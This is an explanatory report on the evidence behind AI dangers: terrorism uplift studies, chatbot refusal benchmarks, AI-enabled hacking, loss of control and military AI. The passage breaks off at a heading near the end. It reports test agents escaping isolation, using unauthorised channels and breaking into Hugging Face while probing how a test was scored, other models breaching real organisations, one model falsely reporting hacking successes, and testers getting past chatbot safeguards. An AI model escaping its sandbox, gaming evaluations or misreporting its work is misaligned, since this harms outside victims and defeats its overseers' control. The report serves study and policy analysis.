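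Most everyday crime falls below California's threshold. If fraudsters used AI to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, they would take $2 billion, but through 100,000 separate thefts rather than a single incident. They would also probably be supervising the AI. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse don't fit the definition, although the EU Code lists them among the harms for companies to consider.

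California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but conceded that they might need further laws if less advanced models became dangerous. People can commit fraud and make abuse images without an advanced model.

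## How strong is the evidence for each danger?

Researchers know far more about some AI dangers than others, even though a law can treat them alike. Their evidence comes from records of past harm, tests of what AI systems can do, and forecasts. People often confuse these kinds of evidence. A test can show that a chatbot gives advice on explosives, but not that anyone has died because of it.

### Terrorism

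The fear that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons rests largely on exams in which chatbots answer virology questions as well as experts do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to carry out tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type that laboratories use for gene therapy, not a dangerous one.

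The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with chatbots cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. The estimate is this imprecise because only nine people succeeded.

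The chatbot group did do better on parts of the work. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group), and they did it about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

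The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn an amateur into a virologist in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about chatbots at the end of 2026, because companies have released much more capable models since then. The trial also did not include trained biologists, whom a terrorist group might recruit, and participants did not have to obtain a laboratory or hide from the police.

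In the two decades after the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorists experimented only with crude versions of such weapons and killed few people with them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. The article nevertheless predicts that AI and synthetic biology will change this. One reason it gives is that the warnings now come from industry leaders rather than politicians. Those leaders know their products well but have no special knowledge of terrorist groups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also predicts that AI will make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous if wars between smaller powers become more common. Its ratings are structured judgements rather than measurements, and they are least certain for biological attacks.

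#### What chatbots will help with

Several organisations have tested whether chatbots will help with more ordinary attacks. In July 2026 the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a benchmark in which it sent almost 2,500 harmful requests to 27 models. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time, according to its report, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). In another 15 per cent of cases they began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content. Around a third of all responses gave "usable uplift" beyond what an attacker could easily find by searching the web.

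The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting hold of firearms. When testers presented technically identical requests in different ways, the compliance rate ranged from 17 to 42 per cent. Two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

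The testers tried to address the usual objection that everything a chatbot says is already on the internet. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the pilot, they ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that material and the chatbots' answers. Of the 27 models, 15 produced at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. Nine gave accurate instructions that somebody could have acted on.

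Each request in the benchmark was a single question in English, with no follow-up, and the testers covered only 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse on their list. The article therefore describes every figure as a lower bound, since a real user would ask again. The figures are a reasonable lower bound on how readily the models help, but not necessarily on harm, because an answer is harmful only if it reaches somebody who wants to use it and can. In the laboratory trial, even people with eight weeks, good equipment and unfiltered chatbots mostly failed. The average is also a poor guide to what a typical user would encounter, since 23 of the 27 models were open-weight and most people use a few closed ones.

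The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, ran a longer and more realistic test in spring 2026. Its investigators posed as attackers and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that outside experts confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

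The GAO described the resulting plans as "largely viable". But the investigators had assembled them partly from outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not always make clear who had contributed what. One chatbot suggested a date when the target event was not taking place, and others supplied inaccurate maps, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and had not compared the chatbots with a search engine. The exercise showed that a skilled and patient team could get past the safeguards of early 2026, but it did not measure how much the team gained by doing so.

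Refusal rates from different tests are hard to compare because testers disagree about what counts as help. In one study, Meta AI assisted with violent requests in 97 per cent of responses and Perplexity in 100 per cent, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. One example was ChatGPT offering campus maps to a user who had asked about school violence. Most universities publish these maps, though offering them in that context is alarming.

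The results also go out of date quickly, and not always because models improve. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. The study measured whether models would try to persuade, not whether anyone would believe them.

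#### What terrorists have done

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. It is rarely possible to establish whether the victims would have lived if the attacker had not had a chatbot. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a case in which a gunman allegedly planned his attack with ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not contact the local police even though its safety team had recommended it.

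The most detailed account of a terrorist organisation's use of AI comes from interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, reported in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. They said the group had used leading chatbots since 2023 to make bombs deadlier, work out how to use captured weapons, study failed attacks and improve its security. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." These recollections can't show how much AI helped the group, but they are evidence that terrorists use it for more than propaganda.

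Sceptics can accept most of this. Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a summary of an academic article, says AI can make terrorists more efficient but finds limited evidence that it significantly improves what they can do. In July 2026 *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that the effect would be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". According to Exame's report on that study, *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks over the past decade. Terrorists tend to stay with methods they trust, because experiments cost money and attract attention. The Boko Haram interviews are consistent with this, since they describe a group doing familiar things better.

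If the sceptics are right, companies and governments have been testing for the wrong attacks. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and rogue AI and pay too little attention to how terrorists actually use their products. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) similarly calls on the companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical or biological ones. The best experiment deals with an attack that nobody has carried out with AI. There has been no comparable trial for the attacks that people have carried out with it.

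#### Predictions of a first major attack

In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich published the Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. As in any pre-mortem, they assume that the disaster has happened and work out what must have gone wrong. They end with nine testable predictions. They count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, which is the threshold in California's law.

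Casper explained some of what they expect in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*:

- The attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.
- Open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, so one of them might match the hacking skills of the best models of mid-2026 by around Christmas.
- There are credible risks of a major event "within months, or a year or two, if not now".
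- Hackers might not need models much more powerful than today's to attack important infrastructure on a large scale. Biological and chemical attacks are harder to predict, because researchers publish less about them and there have been no major incidents.

These predictions differ in how easily they could be proved wrong. The first would be wrong only if the attackers used a closed model with good safeguards, which everyone would consider the least likely choice. The second is much easier to check, and the answer should be known within weeks or months. Casper also said that "something's eventually going to happen", which no event could disprove.

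The nine predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks. A conventional bombing could also injure more than 50 people, and both the GAO's test and the Boko Haram interviews suggest that chatbots can help with such attacks. The first terrorist attack above that threshold might therefore be a lorry bombing, which the predictions do not cover.

### Crime

The evidence for AI-enabled fraud comes from actual cases. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. State of AI, a publication by investors, says deepfake fraud had cost individual companies sums of this size by 2025.

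Nobody has a reliable total for AI-enabled fraud, because victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the message that deceived them, and police forces usually record the type of fraud rather than the software used. Criminals certainly use AI for fraud, but it is far from clear how much of that fraud would have happened anyway.

Most of the detailed evidence on AI in hacking comes from the companies whose models the criminals used. According to Liberal.gr's *Το ChatGPT πρόσφερε συνταγές για βόμβες και συμβουλές για hacking*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that people had used Claude to carry out large-scale extortion, help North Koreans get jobs at foreign technology companies with fake applications, and create ransomware that they sold for up to $1,200. Ardi Janjeva of Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security found the examples worrying but said there was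 not yet a "critical mass" of real cases.

Three months later Anthropic reported a more striking case. It said a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made only a handful of decisions. The model also falsely reported some successes, which slowed the attackers.

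AI developers' reports of misuse are valuable because developers can see users' conversations with their models. But they see only their own customers, so they will miss criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Developers also decide which cases to publish, and they have some reason to make their models look powerful and their security teams look vigilant. Outsiders can rarely check the details.

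#### Tests of hacking ability

Governments and companies know much more about what models can do in tests. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on an attack with 32 steps. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop code that exploits software flaws.

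In a test network, the best systems completed an average of 28.5 of the attack's 32 steps. But such a network may lack staff who would notice an intruder and disconnect the machines. The number of steps also doesn't measure how much damage a criminal would do, which could be much less at a well-defended bank than at a small hospital.

Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in highly secure US government systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies, an unnamed official said in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The exercise demonstrated the model's ability but was not an attack, and it gave the defenders a chance to repair the flaws. The same ability can be disruptive even if no criminal uses it. In October 2026, governments and companies took websites offline because AI models had found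 critical flaws in PHP.

The evidence on cybercrime has the opposite gap from the evidence on conventional terrorism. AI has been tested extensively on hacking, with impressive results, but the public record contains few attacks that AI largely carried out by itself. The published evidence doesn't show whether this is because criminals have been slow to adopt the best tools, defenders have kept up, or victims and investigators have not recognised AI's part in attacks.

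### Loss of control

Until 2026, researchers had seen loss of control mostly in experiments and minor mishaps. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. The models were running with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels, and took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

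According to Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass a test. They do not seem to have been trying to harm Hugging Face, and an engineer there said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The research group METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Either way, they attacked another company in pursuit of an aim that their developers had not intended.

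OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel the login credentials that OpenAI's agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible for the attack.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the behaviour first appeared in May. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

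The evidence for the incident is much better than for most AI incidents because two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page review of it. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the preceding two months, when the company might have prevented the attack.

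Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency. The company had configured those tests wrongly, and one of the models released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. According to Harvard Gazette, agents from these two companies and from Google and Meta broke into hundreds of business and government networks in 2026, including American and Australian ones.

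#### Crime, accident or loss of control?

The attack must at first have looked like a crime to the people at Hugging Face. Investigators normally work out an attacker's intentions from ideology, motives and associates. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that an AI agent has none of these. Its aims depend on training that outsiders may not be able to examine. The victim's records could look much the same whether a criminal directed the agents or nobody did, and the developer holds most of the information needed to tell which happened.

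Whether an intrusion is a crime depends chiefly on what a person knew and intended. The main laws against hacking in the United States and Britain generally apply only when somebody accesses a computer deliberately and without permission. No published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted their models to attack outsiders. The case would be different if an employee had seen the attack on Hugging Face and let it continue in order to find out what the agents would do.

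"Accident" is a reasonable word for harm that nobody intended, but it can make a company sound blameless. A driver who ignores a warning light and then crashes has had an accident but may still have been negligent. OpenAI's missed warnings may also point to negligence, which would help Hugging Face if it wanted to claim compensation, but they do not make the attack a crime of hacking.

Whether control was lost depends on what limits people had set, whether the system went beyond them, and whether anyone could stop it. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they got out. For a time the company could not have stopped the attack, because it did not know its own agents were responsible. The incident was therefore an accident and, by the looser of the official definitions, a loss of control. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a deviation, their mildest degree of loss of control, since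 nothing published suggests it cost anywhere near $1.4 billion.

The Anthropic cases are less clear. Suppose a tester tells a model to break into a practice target but mistakenly leaves a real company's address where the model will find it. If the model mistakes the company for part of the exercise and attacks it, it has done what the tester asked, and the attack is an accident caused by the tester's error. If the model identifies the company as real and carries on, it has gone beyond what anyone wanted. Deciding which happened depends on the model's records from that moment, and even those may not reflect how it actually reached its decision.

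The distinction would hardly matter under the AI Risk Evaluation Act that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed. Stix and colleagues quote the Act's definition of loss of control, which includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, or pursues goals other than the intended ones. Both companies' incidents would probably qualify. Read literally, the definition would also cover the boat that drove in circles in OpenAI's racing game. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise alarms over small events and make the public sceptical about large ones.

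#### What the incidents show about extinction

The break-ins weaken the common objection that loss of control is science fiction. During a company's internal tests of hacking skill, AI agents pursued an aim their developers had not chosen, worked together and attacked outsiders. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, but nobody had designed the tests to make them escape.

The incidents provide much less evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. The agents were trying to do well on a test, they ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and no one was hurt. To threaten humanity, an AI system would also have to keep operating after people discovered it and tried to stop it, and nothing in the published accounts shows that these agents could do so for long. *Signals in the Noise*, which appeared a month before the Hugging Face attack, said current systems had "not fully demonstrated"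 the abilities that its most worrying scenario requires, although the gap was narrowing quickly.

A full argument that AI could cause human extinction has to explain why society's safeguards and ability to recover would not prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines this question and the conditions under which AI could contribute to extinction or permanent collapse. The Hugging Face incident is relevant to those conditions but offers little evidence about recovery, except that in this case people recovered within weeks. RAND, an American research institute, could not rule out extinction but thought it would be immensely hard to cause.

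No one could ever record a case of human extinction, so demanding one before acting would mean never acting. Yet the lack of cases also lets people treat any mishap as an early sign of extinction. It would help to agree beforehand on which events would count as stronger evidence, such as an agent copying itself onto computers its developer could not reach, or concealing its activity for months after people had started looking for it. If several more generations of capable agents did neither, people should be less worried.

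Estimates of the probability of extinction also cover only the scenarios that analysts have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that many risks from frontier AI are "unanticipated by analysts" as well as unobserved. The true risk could be higher than an estimate because the analysts missed some scenarios, or lower because they overlooked ways in which people would respond.

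Statements by AI companies add little evidence. Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic tells investors in its share prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". But companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly so shareholders can't sue them later for leaving one out.

The table below grades how strong the evidence for each danger is, not how severe the harm would be. A danger may still be the most important one even if the evidence for it relies heavily on forecasts.

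| Danger | Recorded cases | Experimental evidence | Reliance on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional terrorism with AI's help | Moderate: dozens of cases, but AI's contribution is uncertain | Moderate: chatbots often give usable help, but nobody has measured how much attackers gain | Low |
| Biological attack with mass casualties | None | Weak: one randomised trial, with a wide interval and models from 2025 | High |
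| Fraud and extortion | Strong that it happens, weak on how much AI adds | Little, and less necessary | Low |
| Cyberattacks that AI largely carries out | Moderate: a few detailed cases, mostly from developers | Strong on ability, weak on damage to defended networks | Medium |
| Temporary loss of control | Strong: several disclosed incidents in 2026, one with a partial outside review | Moderate: tests also show models pursuing unintended aims | Low |
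| Permanent loss of control or extinction | None | Weak and indirect | Almost total |

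## Why is military AI usually handled apart from both?

A gang that breaks into a foreign government's computers commits a crime, but a state may do the same as an authorised intelligence operation. AI companies make this distinction too. In 2025 Anthropic treated hacking by a Chinese state-backed group as misuse of its model Claude, but the usage policy that covered the US military by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

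The law of war draws a similar line. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier has usually committed no crime, but a terrorist who does the same with the same drone has committed murder. Still, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A government that used AI to ignore those duties would be misusing it in the ordinary sense, but officials who write AI policy mostly reserve the word "misuse" for other people and leave the conduct of their own armed forces to military lawyers.

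### What the exclusions say

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). This exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. A system sold to hospitals as well as armies is still covered by the Act, because its purpose is not exclusively military.

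Legislators gave their reasons in an explanatory note, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state. The legislators also thought public international law was "the more appropriate legal framework" for military uses.

The AI Act's exclusion of national security is open to challenge. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal commentary, says it contravenes earlier rulings by EU courts. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when a government made phone companies hand over data to its intelligence agencies. The commentary adds that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act covers. A system that looks for terrorists in a crowd could fall under either.

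The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters had little choice, because the organisation's 1949 founding statute excludes defence from its work. They had more freedom over national security, and decided that governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. Governments must still carry out those activities in line with international law, including human rights law.

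These reasons concern legal authority, and none of them depends on military AI being safer than other AI. The law of war fills only part of the gap. States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, which is a kind of safety check before use, but the protocol does not require them to test whether a model might evade its operators during training. If a European defence ministry built a frontier model purely for its own forces, the AI Act would not require it to assess the risk of loss of control, as a company must. California's law similarly does not cover lawful federal activity.

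### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to agree a binding ban by the end of 2026. The treaty's seventh review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, was the last realistic chance to start negotiating one by then.

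A group of government experts had already agreed on what the rules might contain, though not on whether they should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

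The delegates agreed to two more years of work. Some objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference replaced it with "develop", its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts are to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

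Those states could negotiate without the objectors, as others did over landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but any treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or could have accepted one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, even though its forces depend heavily on drones, some of them partly autonomous.

The dangers discussed in Geneva overlap with both misuse and existential risk. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects are unpredictable. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be a rule about control, since it would depend on whether users could foresee what a weapon would attack. The UN human rights office has also warned that weapons which target people could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, according to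 Anews. A minister who worries about terrorists with autonomous drones therefore has a reason to care about what armies buy. But the proposed rules cover weapons, so they would not apply to an AI model that planned a campaign or advised a general, unless it also selected and attacked targets.

### The military summits and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain, to discuss military uses more widely. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and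 China did not. None of these texts is binding.

The Seoul blueprint covered both misuse and human control. It called for efforts to prevent states or terrorist groups from using AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction. It also said people should keep control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States had launched its own text in The Hague, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Vice-President Kamala Harris promoted a revised version in London on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, which did not have military AI on its agenda. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. The endorsing countries promised to review the legality of military AI, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test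 systems throughout their working lives, and to be able to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The promise to switch systems off deals with loss of control as directly as anything agreed at Bletchley, although the drafters presented it as good military practice. It is voluntary, and no inspectors check compliance. The first version of the declaration included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but American officials removed it before they sought wider support.

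American policy has since changed in tone. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum on military AI with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

### Biden, Xi and nuclear weapons

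Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, and American officials had publicly asked China and Russia to match them.

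The statement is one sentence long. It does not define human control, has no means of verification and no legal force, and Russia did not join it. It was still worth having, because neither country gave up anything it was known to want. A leader who let software decide to start a nuclear war would also give up personal power.

Biden and Xi's wording covers only the decision itself, not what leads up to it. Suppose an AI system detects an apparent attack, estimates the casualties and recommends a response, and the president has eight minutes to choose. A person would still make the decision, as the wording requires, but using information nobody had time to check. The Seoul blueprint would cover this case better because its wording includes "informing" the decision.

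### Could military AI cause an existential catastrophe?

Researchers connect military AI to existential risk mainly through nuclear decisions, escalation too fast for people to follow, and weapons controlled by systems with the wrong aims.

The nuclear worry has the longest history. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the satellites' sensors. People often tell this story as a warning against removing humans from such decisions, but it also supports the case for better technology, because a more accurate system might not have raised the alarm.

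AI could improve nuclear warning by comparing many sensors at once. But nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so designers would have to train the system on simulations. An officer who had watched it perform well for years might be slow to doubt it when it mattered. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND described a different danger in 2018. If AI made it possible to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, that enemy might fear losing its deterrent and fire early. Human control over the launch would not remove this danger, because a person acting out of fear would order it.

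There is no public record of AI causing a nuclear false alarm. The likely scale of a nuclear war is better understood than the chance of AI causing one. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die of famine after a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia. That would be the worst catastrophe in history, though even by this estimate a large part of humanity would survive.

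The fear of rapid escalation comes partly from finance. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped American share prices to collapse and mostly recover within about half an hour. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but two hostile armies share no authority that could pause a battle between their machines.

Most of the evidence on escalation comes from war games. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models in simulated crises and reported in early 2026 that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games.

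These results are a good reason to keep chatbots away from nuclear command, but they are weak evidence about real wars. The models faced no real consequences and may have responded as if the exercise were fiction, and generals don't have to follow a model's advice. Faster analysis could even slow a crisis down if it gave leaders a clear picture sooner and more time to think. Whether they used that time to think would depend on how much they feared the other side would strike first.

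During its 2026 conflict with Iran, the US military said it used advanced AI tools but that people made the final decisions, Fox News reported. Outsiders can't easily judge how much protection that gives, because an officer makes the final decision whether they study a strike for an hour or approve it in five seconds. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

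The last worry is that armies will give weapons to misaligned systems. Most autonomous weapons in use are too simple to pose much of this risk. A drone that recognises tanks, for example, cannot plan and stops when its battery runs out. The concern is more serious for general-purpose models that direct other systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while trying to do well on a test. They had to find and exploit security flaws to get in, whereas a military agent might have authorised access to weapons from the start.

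No military AI system is publicly known to have pursued aims of its own. Armies have strong reasons to avoid building one, because a weapon they can't control is useless to them. But they also keep their failures secret, and the UN's scientific panel on AI is not allowed to study military systems, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for civilian AI.

#### Would greater precision help?

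Supporters of military AI argue that it will make fewer mistakes than frightened or exhausted people. One good example is from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told their captain that it was descending towards them.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The battery's operators had only seconds to question the classification, and they fired, killing the two airmen aboard.

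Precision matters a great deal to civilians near a battlefield, and it could lower the risk of escalation if fewer strikes hit the wrong people. But it does little about misalignment, because greater accuracy makes a system with the wrong goal more dangerous. A government that expects a war to kill fewer civilians may also be more willing to start one, although evidence that AI has had this effect is hard to find.

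### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract dispute brought these arguments into American courts in 2026. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. No American law bans fully autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" could have included them.

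Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because of their unreliability, not because it opposed war. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partly autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and said he would not knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the department to improve their reliability, but the department had not accepted.

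He refused mass surveillance for almost the opposite reason, because he feared that AI would work. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". In the terms used for civilian AI, he saw autonomous weapons mainly as a danger of malfunction, and mass surveillance as misuse by the state, even where it was legal. He used the word "existential" once, to describe the importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies.

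Hegseth saw the company as the danger. At a meeting on 24 February, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the two threats were contradictory, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second implied that Claude was essential to it.

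On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that the company was "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk" by trying to make the department obey its terms of service. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the department's technical case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the military would be using "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said the company had demanded a role in approving operations.

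The court found little to support this. Anthropic could not see the military's instructions to Claude, nor could it alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Its two restrictions existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The claim about approving operations came from a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the department called to ask. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

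Apart from the risk of sabotage, the Pentagon can also argue that an elected government, unlike a company, is answerable for how it fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. A commander who had to call a company in San Francisco during a missile attack could reasonably object. The simplest remedy was to buy from another supplier. Anthropic accepted that the department could do this and offered to make the switch easier.

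#### Two rulings

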